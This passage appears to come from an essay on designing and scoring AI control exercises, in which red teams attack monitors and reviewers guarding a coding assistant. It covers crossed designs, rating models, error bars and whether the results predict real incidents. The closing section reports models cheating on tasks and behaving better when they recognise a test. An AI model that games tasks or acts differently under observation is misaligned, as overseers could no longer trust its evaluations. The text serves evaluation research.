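| 4. Repeat | Goes through steps 1 to 3 again, up to a limit set in advance | Gets the same budget each time |
| 5. Sealed final | Freezes the last version and makes no more repairs | A new team attacks, knowing the design and all the earlier attacks |

The final needs new attackers because defenders often fit their repairs too closely to the last attack. In the SILENTSHIELD test, the agency's defenders identified one of the red team's tools and wrote rules that found several similar ones but missed all six other families of tools the attackers were using. CISA adds that the defenders were used to catching their own organisation's red teams, which relied on particular methods. A blue team that plays four rounds against the same opponents could easily become used to their methods in the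 same way.

The final also protects against a company stopping after a lucky round. Suppose a defence contains 80 per cent of attacks on average and never improves. In a round of 50 independent attacks, it has a 19 per cent chance of containing at least 43, a score of at least 86 per cent. If the company plays up to five rounds and stops as soon as it reaches 86 per cent, it has a 65 per cent chance of reaching that score by luck. The final removes this bias if it takes place whatever the earlier scores were and the company cannot keep repeating it to get a better result.

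The organisers can reasonably end the alternating rounds early if the red team uses its whole budget without finding a new method, or if another repair would push usefulness below its minimum. If the rounds run out while the red team is still finding new methods, the organisers should hold the final anyway and report that new methods were still being found. A company that repairs the defence after the final needs another final, with another new team, before it can publish a containment rate for the repaired version.

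The teams should not cooperate until the measurement is over. In the bank tests, the two sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. In the SILENTSHIELD test, the red team worked with the defenders for three months after the secret phase, and the agency became measurably faster at responding to known techniques. If they had worked together earlier, it would have been impossible to tell how good the agency had been on its own.

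### Measuring time

A containment rate does not distinguish between a defence that catches an attack in its first minute and one that catches it just before the damage. Maennel proposes recording five times for every attack:

| Time | Event | Example for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | The attack starts | The red team takes its first step |
| *t*₂ | The attack succeeds | Flawed code reaches a release |
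| *t*₃ | The defenders detect it | A reviewer recognises the attack |
| *t*₄ | They start to respond | Someone suspends the assistant |
| *t*₅ | They restore normal service | The flaw is gone and the assistant is back at work |

The *time to compromise*, *t*₂ − *t*₁, measures how long the defence held. The gap between *t*₃ and *t*₄ shows how long people hesitated or waited for permission, which can matter more than the quality of the monitor. The events may come in a different order, because a defence that works detects the attack before *t*₂. If it also contains the attack, *t*₂ does not occur.

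Maennel tried the method at Locked Shields in 2017, on an attack meant to spill the fuel at a simulated airport. Of the 19 blue teams, four lost all their fuel, two stopped a spill in time, and 13 never had a spill. The main lesson was about record-keeping. The scoring system showed that one team had stopped its first spill at 07:44, but the team reported noticing nothing suspicious until 09:00. Presumably somebody had fixed the problem without telling the person who wrote the reports. Even the attackers' notes were three minutes off about when the spill began.

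Organisers should therefore take the times from logs. This is easier for a coding assistant than for most networks, because its actions, the monitor's flags and the reviewers' decisions pass through software that can record them. Organisers should test the recording during the rehearsal, since a technical fault at Locked Shields prevented Maennel from getting the network data that would have replaced the teams' reports.

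The 13 teams without a spill have no time-to-compromise figure, but leaving them out would be a serious mistake. Suppose ten red teams each spend up to 200 hours attacking each of two defences. Eight get through the first defence and two get through the second, after an average of 100 and 20 hours respectively. If the organisers average only the successful attacks, the first defence seems five times better, although it failed four times as often.

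Counting each failure as 200 hours gives averages of 120 and 164 hours. That puts the defences in a more sensible order but still understates how long they held, because nobody knows when the remaining teams would have got in. It is better to report the share of attacks that each defence had withstood after 50, 100 and 200 hours. For the second defence, the organisers can say the typical time to compromise is more than 200 hours, but not how much more. They should also report that both successful attacks on it came early, which suggests a weakness that some attackers spot quickly and others miss.

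Some attacks end early for reasons unrelated to the defence. Say that five red teams attack. One succeeds after 40 hours, a fault in the test system stops another at 60, a third succeeds at 120, and two are still trying at 200. Counting the interrupted attack as a failure would give the defence a survival rate of 60 per cent, and leaving it out would give 50. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial, counts each attack for as long as it lasted. Four of five were still unsuccessful after the first success, and two of the three that remained were still unsuccessful after the next:

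> 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53

The estimated chance that the defence holds for 200 hours is 53 per cent, though five attacks are far too few for a precise figure. The method assumes that interrupted attacks would have done about as well as the others. That is reasonable if a power cut stopped the attack, but not if the team gave up because it was getting nowhere. Such a team should count as unsuccessful for the full 200 hours.

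### When to run it again

A European bank has to repeat its test at least every three years, although the European Central Bank can change the interval, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). A fixed interval suits institutions whose systems change gradually. On that three-year schedule, an AI developer that releases a model every three months would test only one model in 12. Developers should instead rerun the exercise when something important changes, and repeat only the parts that the change affects.

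| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model | The estimate of what the attacker can do, then free play with the new model helping the red team. Also usefulness and false alarms, because its ordinary work will look different |
| New tools or permissions for the model | The list of forbidden outcomes, and free play that uses the new access |
| A changed monitor or threshold | The reference attacks, against both the old and the new version |
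| Fewer reviewers, or a longer queue | The reviewers' part, without notice |
| A real incident | A copy of the incident and several variations on it |

The company should finish the rerun before it gives a new model or tool access to real work. Otherwise the model will run under an untested defence until the result arrives. After a real incident, the company has to restrict the model before testing. The test should include variations on the attack, because the defenders will already have blocked the exact one used in the incident.

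Most reruns can be small. If the monitor is a program, a company can replay the reference attacks against a new version overnight without involving any reviewers. A new model should go through the full exercise if it is clearly more capable than the last one or will have more access. For a minor update, it may be enough to give the old and new models the same harmless coding and planning tasks, and run the full exercise only if the new one does noticeably better.

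Small changes can also add up. If a company adjusts its monitor every month and each adjustment lowers containment by two points, no monthly comparison will look alarming, but containment will have fallen by 12 points in half a year. The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through a full exercise, not with the previous month's. It should also run a full exercise once a year even if nothing seems to have changed, since staff leave and habits slip without anyone recording a change.

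Repeating an exercise with the same attacks favours the blue team, because its monitor and reviewers gradually learn them. But if the organisers replace all the attacks, they can't tell whether a change in score comes from the defence or from the new attacks. A reasonable compromise is to replace about a third each time and report scores for the old and new ones separately. If containment rises to 95 per cent on the old attacks but stays at 75 per cent on the new ones, the blue team has probably just learned the old attacks.

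## Separating the defence from the teams

Suppose a red team makes 40 attacks on a defence, and the defence contains 36 of them. That 90 per cent containment rate could mean that the defence is good or that the attackers are poor. More attacks by the same team would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the rate depends on both the strength of the defence and the skill of the attackers.

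Published comparisons often have this limitation. *ACEA* (2026), which describes a platform where AI attackers and defenders play each other, compares several defences using a single attacker, and most of its figures come from one run of thirty rounds. These results show which defence did better against that attacker, but another attacker might have reversed the order.

### Every team against every defence

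In a *crossed design*, every red team attacks every defence. Here is how that might look with two defences, three red teams and 40 attempts per pairing:

| Attempts contained | Weak team | Middling team | Strong team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 36 (90%) | 28 (70%) | 18 (45%) | 82 of 120 (68%) |
| Defence Y | 38 (95%) | 34 (85%) | 28 (70%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

Defence Y is better against every team. But if the company had paid for only two of these six pairings, and had happened to test X against the weak team and Y against the strong one, it would have seen 90 per cent for X and 70 per cent for Y, and chosen X.

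Amazon ran a real contest on this plan in 2025. As Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, describe it, five university teams built attacking bots and five built safe coding assistants. Each bot posed as a user and tried to get each assistant to write vulnerable or malicious code, or to explain a cyberattack, in 200 conversations per pairing. The attacker was therefore a hostile user and not the assistant itself, and the assistants were small models, so the percentages say little about control measures. But the organisers published the result of every pairing, so anyone can work out what a smaller contest would have found. These are the shares of conversations in which the defence held in the first tournament:

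| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 73.5% | 57.5% | 40.5% | 66.5% | 41.0% |
| Attacker 2 | 91.0% | 56.0% | 42.0% | 86.0% | 32.5% |
| Attacker 3 | 98.5% | 97.5% | 37.0% | 93.5% | 21.0% |
| Attacker 4 | 95.5% | 76.5% | 52.0% | 95.5% | 39.0% |
| Attacker 5 | 92.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 73.5% |
| Average | 90.1% | 75.1% | 50.3% | 87.1% | 41.4% |

D2 did better than D3 against all five attackers. But if D2 had been tested only against attacker 2, and D3 only against attacker 5, D3 would have scored higher, with 80 per cent to D2's 56 per cent.

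A crossed design works only if each defence stays the same until every team has attacked it. The rankings in Amazon's competition changed a lot from one tournament to the next. Sahai and colleagues think this was because the defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them, so the most successful attackers of one tournament met the best-prepared defenders in the next.

Human red teams change too. A team that spends 200 hours on X before turning to Y will have learned from X and may be bored. The organisers should have half the teams start with X and half with Y, which requires an even number of teams.

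### One strength for each side

Statisticians have a standard way to summarise such a table. They give each defence a strength *D* and each red team a strength *R*, and assume that

> chance of containment = *D* ÷ (*D* + *R*)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It can be written as a logistic regression, which lets the analyst add other influences, such as the difficulty of the task or the day of the attack. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, military testers use models of this family to allow for day-to-day variation in trials against an opposing force that reacts.

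Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the analyst can set the weak team's strength to 1. The strengths that best fit the first table are then about 3.7 for the middling team, 9.8 for the strong team, 8.4 for defence X and 21.8 for defence Y. These five strengths reproduce all six results to within half an attempt.

The formula also shows why we can learn so little from a single pairing. A defence of strength 9 contains 90 per cent of attacks from a team of strength 1, and a defence of strength 90 contains the same share from a team of strength 10. Even the full table gives only relative strengths. If a scheming model had a strength of 50, X would contain about 14 per cent of its attacks and Y about 30 per cent, but we can't tell from the table whether 50 is the right figure.

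The model fits the invented table well because I gave no team a speciality, so to speak; real teams have them.

No single ranking can describe the five attackers, because Amazon's attacker 3 was the best of them against D3 and D5 and the worst against D1 and D2. If each attacker had a single strength, D2 should have held against attacker 3 in 34 per cent of conversations, based on attacker 1's results against D2 and D5 and attacker 3's result against D5. It held in 97.5 per cent.

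This is likely to be common in control exercises. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) cites an argument that single rankings can fail whenever the best strategy depends on the opponent's, as it does for a red team that adapts to each defence. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when strengths do not fit on one scale, chess-style ratings depend on who plays whom. The proof concerns players who can all meet each other, but uneven pairings cause the same problem when attackers face only defences. D2 would look better than D4 if attacker 3 had made nine-tenths of the attacks, although D4 did better against the other four attackers.

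Organisers should therefore compare the model's predictions with the actual results before they publish any strengths. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, organisers should publish the full table of results, because a ranking of the red teams would mislead. The model also fails when no red team breaches a defence. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains that the usual estimates do not exist when a player has no wins. If the red side never wins, the defence's estimated strength is infinite.

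### How much 40 attempts can show

If a defence gets through 40 independent attempts without a breach, the organisers can rule out only breach rates above about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a defence with a true rate of 7.2 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of that result. Doctors estimate this upper limit as roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* cases without a complication, a shortcut that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

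To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the defence would have to stop about 3,000 attempts in a row. At four hours per attempt, as in the coding-assistant example, the red team would need about 12,000 hours. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers who see a count of zero should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If the referees miss a breach, the attempt is also counted as stopped.

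Most AI evaluations calculate error bars with a formula that works badly in this case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the formula gives a margin of error of zero when every attempt has the same result. In the paper's simulations with 100 data points, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is 77 to 96 per cent for X against the weak team and 55 to 82 per cent for Y against the strong team.

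All these figures assume independent attempts, but attempts by one team using one idea are not independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such dependence using mathematics problems for a small AI model. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, scores varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

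Survey statisticians have long corrected for this. If *n* attempts come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then the attempts are worth about as much as

> *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Take 40 attempts that use four ideas ten times each. With the *ρ* of 0.74 that Qiu found for templates, they are worth about five independent attempts, and the upper limit after no breaches rises from 7 per cent to roughly 45. But Qiu also looked at programming tasks from the same software project, where *ρ* was typically only 0.034. With that value, the 40 attempts would be worth about 31.

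Nobody knows which figure is closer for attacks on control measures, so organisers should estimate *ρ* from the rehearsal or from earlier exercises. They can't always estimate it from the exercise itself, because a single red team provides no information about how much red teams differ. Similarly, in Qiu's most extreme test, all 40 tasks came from one project, so intervals based on resampling whole projects had only one project to resample and never contained the true score.

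Recent guidance on error bars mostly warns that they are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating error bars, notes that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for repeated sampling of the same item.

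The right error bar also depends on what the company wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance that the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to red teams. Y leads X by 5, 15 and 25 percentage points against the three teams, an average of 15:

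| Question | 95% interval for Y's lead |
|---|---|
| How much better is Y against these three teams? | 5 to 25 points |
| How much better is Y against red teams like these in general? | 10 points behind to 40 points ahead |

The first interval treats the 240 attempts as independent, while the second treats the three teams as a sample of three. A company worried about a scheming model needs the second interval, because the model is not one of those teams. More attempts by the same teams would hardly narrow this interval. NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its tests on 22 AI models, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions. With only three red teams, the results would depend mostly on those assumptions.

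Reference attacks improve precision with less effort, because both defences face the same attacks and the analyst can compare the results attack by attack. Suppose one defence stops 80 of 100 reference attacks and another stops 70. If the analyst treats the results as separate samples, the 10-point lead has a margin of error of about 12 points. But suppose 68 attacks fail against both defences and 18 succeed against both. The defences then differ on only 14 attacks, with the first stopping 12 and the second stopping the other two. Comparing the results attack by attack reduces the margin of error to about 7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to more than two systems.

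### The average or the worst case

A defence can do very well on average and still fail almost completely against one attacker. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest for image-recognition systems that Google Brain held in 2017. Entrants submitted 107 defences and 156 programs that altered images to fool a classifier. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences and ranked each defence by its average result against them.

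| Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2nd place | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |

The defence ranked 24th had the best worst-case result. The attackers could not query the defences they would face, so an attacker who could study them might have done more damage.

Amazon's third tournament, with new versions of the bots, had a similar split:

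| Official rank | Average | Against the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 16.5% |

The second-placed defence held in at least 99 per cent of conversations with three of the attackers, which kept its average high, but it failed in about two-thirds of conversations with the strongest attacker. The third-placed defence had the best worst-case result, although its six-point lead over the winner is within the margin of error.

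For a scheming model, the worst case is a better guide than the average. Under the exercise's assumptions, the model may know how the defence works, so it would choose the attack most likely to succeed instead of picking one at random. The average also depends on which teams the organisers invited. Two more teams as weak as the first would raise X's average from 68 to 77 per cent without any change to X. An average makes sense if the model cannot find out which defence it faces, or as a steadier measure of whether a defence is improving. The worst case can still be too optimistic, because it reflects only the attacks these teams found.

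It can also be too pessimistic, because the attack that did best was probably lucky as well as good. Suppose a red team tries 20 methods ten times each, and every method has a true success rate of 20 per cent. The best of the 20 will succeed 4.5 times out of ten on average, so it will seem more than twice as good as it is. The red team is right to look for its best method, since a scheming model would too. But the organisers should then run that method on fresh tasks, perhaps 40, and use only those results to estimate the worst case. Kurakin and colleagues similarly kept 5,000 new images secret for their final, so that entrants could not tune their programs to them.

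New tasks have to come from sources that haven't already been used. Qiu first split the mathematics templates into two sets with none in common, then noticed that many templates in both sets came from the same original questions. Separating the sets by original question barely changed the main result, but organisers can't count on this. If the red team developed its method on one part of the company's code, the new tasks should come from another part.

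The definition of success can introduce a different kind of "best of many". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two ways to attack a chatbot's safeguards, with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The first method got credit if the best of 392 responses was a success, while the second had one try. A method with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Two control exercises can differ in the same way if one counts every attempt separately and the other counts a forbidden outcome as prevented only when all attempts at it fail.

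### When full crossing costs too much

Pairing each of five defences with each of five human teams takes 5,000 hours at 200 hours per pairing. Automated attacks take much less time. In the 2017 contest, the organisers ran each attack program once and gave the same altered images to every defence. A control exercise can replay its reference attacks in much the same way. Free play by human teams takes the most time, so it makes sense to leave out some pairings there.

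With four defences and four teams, for example, each team could attack two defences:

| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C | Defence D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Attacks | Attacks | | |
| Team 2 | | Attacks | Attacks | |
| Team 3 | | | Attacks | Attacks |
| Team 4 | Attacks | | | Attacks |

This takes eight pairings instead of 16. No team attacks both A and C, but the strength model can still estimate how they compare, because team 1 attacks A and B and team 2 attacks B and C. If teams 1 and 2 attacked only A and B, and teams 3 and 4 only C and D, no team would connect the two pairs of defences, and no calculation could tell whether one pair was better or had just faced weaker teams.

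Leaving out pairings works only if the model is roughly right. In the invented example, if the strong team had never attacked X, the model would predict from the other five results that X contains about 20 of the team's 40 attempts, close to the actual 18. The same kind of prediction for Amazon's attacker 3 gave 34 per cent instead of 97.5. Organisers who use a partial design should therefore run one or two of the missing pairings as a check. If the predictions are far off, they need to run the rest as well.

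Another option is to have one team attack every defence while the others attack one each. This is simple but gives that team a lot of influence over the results. If attacker 3 had been that team, Amazon would have ranked D2 above D4. Using two such teams with different training would be safer.

Or the organisers can run two stages, a short round for all the defences and then a full crossing of the best two. The second stage needs new tasks, and its scores should not include the first round, because the two finalists probably scored well there partly by luck.

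A company with one defence and one red team can still improve on a single pairing by having the team also attack an older defence that other teams have already attacked. If earlier teams got 12 of 40 attempts through the old defence and the new team gets three of 40 through, its failure against the current defence is weak evidence that the defence is strong.

### What the published report should contain

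An outsider cannot rerun the exercise and has to judge it from what the organisers publish.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Threat | The claim under test, and any ability of the attacker that the defence did not have to withstand |
| Rules | What each side knew, its budget, the forbidden outcomes, and the grounds for giving help or cancelling an attack |
| Staffing | Who employed the teams and referees, which AI models they used, and how each red team did against the practice defence |
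| Hours | Time and computing power used in each pairing, and the order in which each team met the defences |
| Rule changes | What changed, when and why, and whether the organisers had already seen results |
| Every attempt | Team, defence, task, idea, outcome and each referee's ruling, including attempts that failed or that the organisers cancelled |
| Alternative scores | The average, the worst case, and the result under each scoring formula chosen in advance |
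| Flaws found | Artifacts and faults, whether the organisers fixed them, and which side the rest probably favoured |

Reasonable rule changes can still make results hard to compare. After the first tournament, Amazon's attackers said that 200 conversations were too few to learn how each defence worked, so the organisers added 200 unscored ones per pairing before each later tournament. A reader unaware of this might assume that different scores meant the defences had changed.

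The record of attempts should be detailed enough for someone else to count them differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't make clear how success rates were calculated, and they had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked enough detail. They also recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases for each. But the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Organisers can check for such differences by having a second panel review a sample of rulings for each defence.

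Amazon's tables show how much an outsider can learn from such detail. In the first tournament, D4 had the second-best defence rate but came fourth, because it had lost a quarter of its usefulness and the formula raised usefulness to the fourth power. Simple multiplication would have put it third. In the third tournament, 119 of the third-placed defence's 1,000 conversations ended in a failure, presumably a technical one, and the organisers' totals count these as successful attacks:

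| Treatment of the 119 failures | Defence rate | Place by defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successful attacks (the official result) | 75.0% | 3rd |
| Leave them out | 85.1% | 2nd, 0.3 points behind the winner |
| Count them as successful defences | 86.9% | 1st |

A coding assistant that crashes does no harm but also does no work, so a control exercise should count the crash as a loss of usefulness, unless the red team caused the crash in order to get past the defence.

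## How well exercise results predict real incidents

People who read a containment rate usually want to know whether the defence would stop a future attack by a scheming model. *Predictive validity* is how well exercise results forecast what happens in real incidents. An exercise with fair rules and a strong red team can still lack predictive validity.

To measure predictive validity, researchers need exercise results that somebody recorded in advance, reliable records of the incidents that followed, and enough of both to rule out luck. Suppose five companies had published these figures:

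| Company | Containment in the exercise | Containment of real attacks in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 75% |
| C | 80% | 55% |
| D | 70% | 50% |
| E | 60% | 35% |

The exercises ranked the companies in the same order as the real incidents did, except that A and B were swapped. Chance alone would produce a ranking this close about once in 24 times. But every company's containment rate was lower for real attacks than for staged ones, by an average of 22 percentage points. These exercises would be good for comparing defences but poor for predicting how many attacks will get through.

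Nobody seems to have such a table for AI control, and other fields have only fragments of one.

### Why the evidence is scarce

Real attacks are rare, so a good record is only weak evidence that an exercise's result was accurate. Suppose a defence contains 90 per cent of attacks in an exercise, and the company then stops all three of the attacks it notices in a year. The chance of stopping all three is 73 per cent if the defence really contains 90 per cent of attacks, but it is still 22 per cent if the defence contains only 60 per cent. The count also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

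Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, drew on more than 70 public health exercises that they had designed and evaluated. They found that many agencies were reluctant to share their results for fear of public criticism, and that agencies very rarely used the same measures. Their work did not cover whether performance in an exercise predicts performance in a real emergency. AI developers also fear public criticism, and they have a legitimate worry about telling attackers what works.

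The most awkward obstacle to checking exercise scores against real incidents is that people act on the scores. Suppose ten companies score 60 per cent and ten score 90. The weaker ten improve their defences to match the others, and the next year all 20 contain about the same share of real attacks. A researcher who compared those attacks with the original scores would conclude that exercises predict nothing, even though the scores may have been accurate for the defences in place at the time.

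A responsible company will repair a weak defence rather than leave it in place for research, so researchers should compare each incident with the exercise score of the version that was running at the time. They can do this only if the company reruns the exercise after major repairs.

### Forecasting attacks and clicks

Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, tested whether ratings based on known software flaws could predict how long a computer system would withstand attackers. Security staff commonly give each flaw a standard severity score. The researchers used 18 methods to turn these scores into a rating for a whole system and compared the ratings with the time attackers needed for 34 successful attacks in an international cyber defence exercise.

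The ratings did not accurately reflect the time to compromise. Those that used more of the data did better, and those based only on the most severe flaw were less promising. This does not contradict the advice to judge a defence by its worst result, because in a control exercise that result comes from an attack somebody has carried out, not from a severity score assigned to a flaw.

People made the attacks during an exercise, so the study cannot show whether exercises predict real incidents. It also covered only successful attacks, which leaves out systems that withstood attack. It does suggest that a developer should not replace an exercise with a checklist of known weaknesses.

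There is much more data on simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff fake fraudulent emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight monthly rounds at a large Californian health organisation in 2023. The 19,789 employees knew that the tests happened but not when. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to none, and used ten different phishing emails.

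Employees in the training groups clicked on the links only 1.7 percentage points less often than the others. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked the link in a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about holiday policy. A company that used the first email in spring and the second in autumn would see its click rate rise 17-fold, even if its staff had become no easier to fool. Ho and colleagues therefore distrust earlier studies that had no control group and reported falling click rates, because the later emails may have been less convincing.

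Individual results were also a poor guide to later ones. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. If the same people had fallen for the tests every time, that figure would have been only about 31 per cent, the share who clicked on the most effective email. If everyone had been equally likely to click, it would have been roughly 64 per cent, given an average click rate of 12.7 per cent and about 7.5 emails per person:

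> 1 − (1 − 0.127)^7.5 ≈ 0.64

The actual figure is much closer to the second, so avoiding one email was a poor predictor of whether a person would avoid the next. If tests of the same people by the same organisation predict each other this badly, we shouldn't expect one round of a control exercise to predict a real attack of a different kind, and a forecast needs many varied attacks.

Even this large study did not record whether the people who clicked also fell for real fraud. The organisation had set its email filters to let the fake messages through. A mistake in those settings caused the filters to catch nearly all the messages to one group of employees in each of two months. The click rates therefore measure only how staff responded, while a real attacker also has to get past the filters. Similarly, a control exercise that tests only the reviewers cannot predict how well the whole defence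 will work.

One study that Ho and colleagues cite did use real incidents. Kweon and colleagues found that among 7,089 Korean organisations, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. The result is encouraging, but well-run organisations may train more and also have better security for other reasons. The study also measured training time, not test scores.

### Learning is not forecasting

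Most of the evidence in favour of exercises shows that people learn from them. The best example comes from Manchester, where health services held two exercises in March 2017. In the first, they discussed a plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. In the other, they simulated a bombing and shooting with 187 casualties in real time. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment.

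Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, nearly all in Manchester, and interviewed 21. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt significantly better prepared by their training than those who had not. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other 17 questions about the response, such as how well they had done personally and how clear their role was.

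This difference remains significant after the usual correction for making 18 comparisons, one of which could easily look significant by chance. Some staff who had missed the exercises followed colleagues who had attended, so the lack of other differences counts less against the exercises. In the interviews, people described specific benefits. One said that managers would not have used the new casualty plan that night without the confidence they had gained from the simulation.

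Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. The responders' accounts are detailed and plausible, but "objective" overstates evidence based on what they said about themselves. The study also did not compare anyone's exercise score with how they did in May, so it provides no evidence on whether exercise scores predict performance in real incidents.

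Learning from an exercise can make its results a worse forecast. Staff in Manchester fixed some basic problems with the blood supply between the exercise in March and the bombing in May, so a score from the exercise would have been too low for the organisation that responded. If the next emergency had come five years later, after many of the staff had left, the same score might have been too high.

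The wider literature has the same gap. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. They reviewed 15 studies for advice on running exercises, and ten of these described a single exercise. Olsborg, Østby and colleagues, in *An empirical study of socio-technical information security exercises*, interviewed eight people from four Norwegian municipalities a year after a cyber exercise. They found signs of learning in all four municipalities and organisational changes in two. The exercise network had only four applications, compared with about 250 in a normal municipality. This difference would matter a lot if the results were used to predict real incidents, though it may not matter much for teaching.

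### The break-in at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant and reached the facility that stores highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) summarises the office's earlier inquiry, which found that guards had responded ineptly to alarms, critical security equipment was out of order, and staff had misunderstood security procedures and communicated badly. The inquiry also concluded that the contractor's management and federal oversight had failed to identify and correct early signs of these problems.

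A mock attack that the site knew about in advance might have missed several of these failures, because guards would have responded to the alarms and managers could have had the equipment repaired first.

Inspectors arrived a month after the break-in to examine the site's security. Late on 29 August, one of them found a copy of a written test, with the answers attached, in a guard supervisor's patrol car. The guards were due to take the test the next day.

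The inspectors had emailed the test to the plant's operator to check that the questions were accurate. The operator sent it to a manager at the guard company, and within a day supervisors there were sharing it as a training aid. They said they had not meant to cheat and had not noticed the heading that marked it as a test. But one officer had told colleagues by email not to leave the questions lying around, and the inspector general did not find the explanation credible.

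Federal officials at the site did not know enough about the guards' work to check the questions themselves, so the inspectors asked the contractor to review a test of its own performance. An AI developer's auditors could easily face the same problem, because the people who know most about a monitor are usually those who built it. Auditors can ask these people to check old or sample questions without showing them the real ones.

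The inspectors rewrote the test, so the leak did not spoil this result. But a contractor official said he had handled such material in the same way at another high-security site, and the inspector general thought other leaks might have gone undiscovered. Researchers who compare old inspection scores with later incidents would be using some scores from tests that may have leaked.

A single break-in cannot show that inspections fail to predict break-ins, even if the site had passed every earlier test. Suppose 50 sites have good grades and a 1 per cent chance each of a break-in per year, while ten sites have poor grades and a 5 per cent chance each. The grades would be very informative, but the next break-in would be as likely to happen at a well-graded site as at a poorly graded one, because there are five times as many well-graded sites. Researchers can learn from a break-in how security fails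 and what an exercise ought to include. To find out whether grades predict break-ins, they would need the records of all 60 sites, including those where nothing happened.

### Models that recognise tests

Guards and email users can recognise that they are being tested, but this problem is more serious with AI models. *Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

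A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic also looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantial choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company said little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

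A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the effect is in the same direction as in results described by Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, where models did more covert harm when researchers reduced their test awareness and less when researchers increased it.

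A developer who had seen only the 7 per cent would have expected about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the extra sentence. Forecasts based on a red team's results suffer much less from this problem, because its members are trying to win. The chance of harm has two parts:

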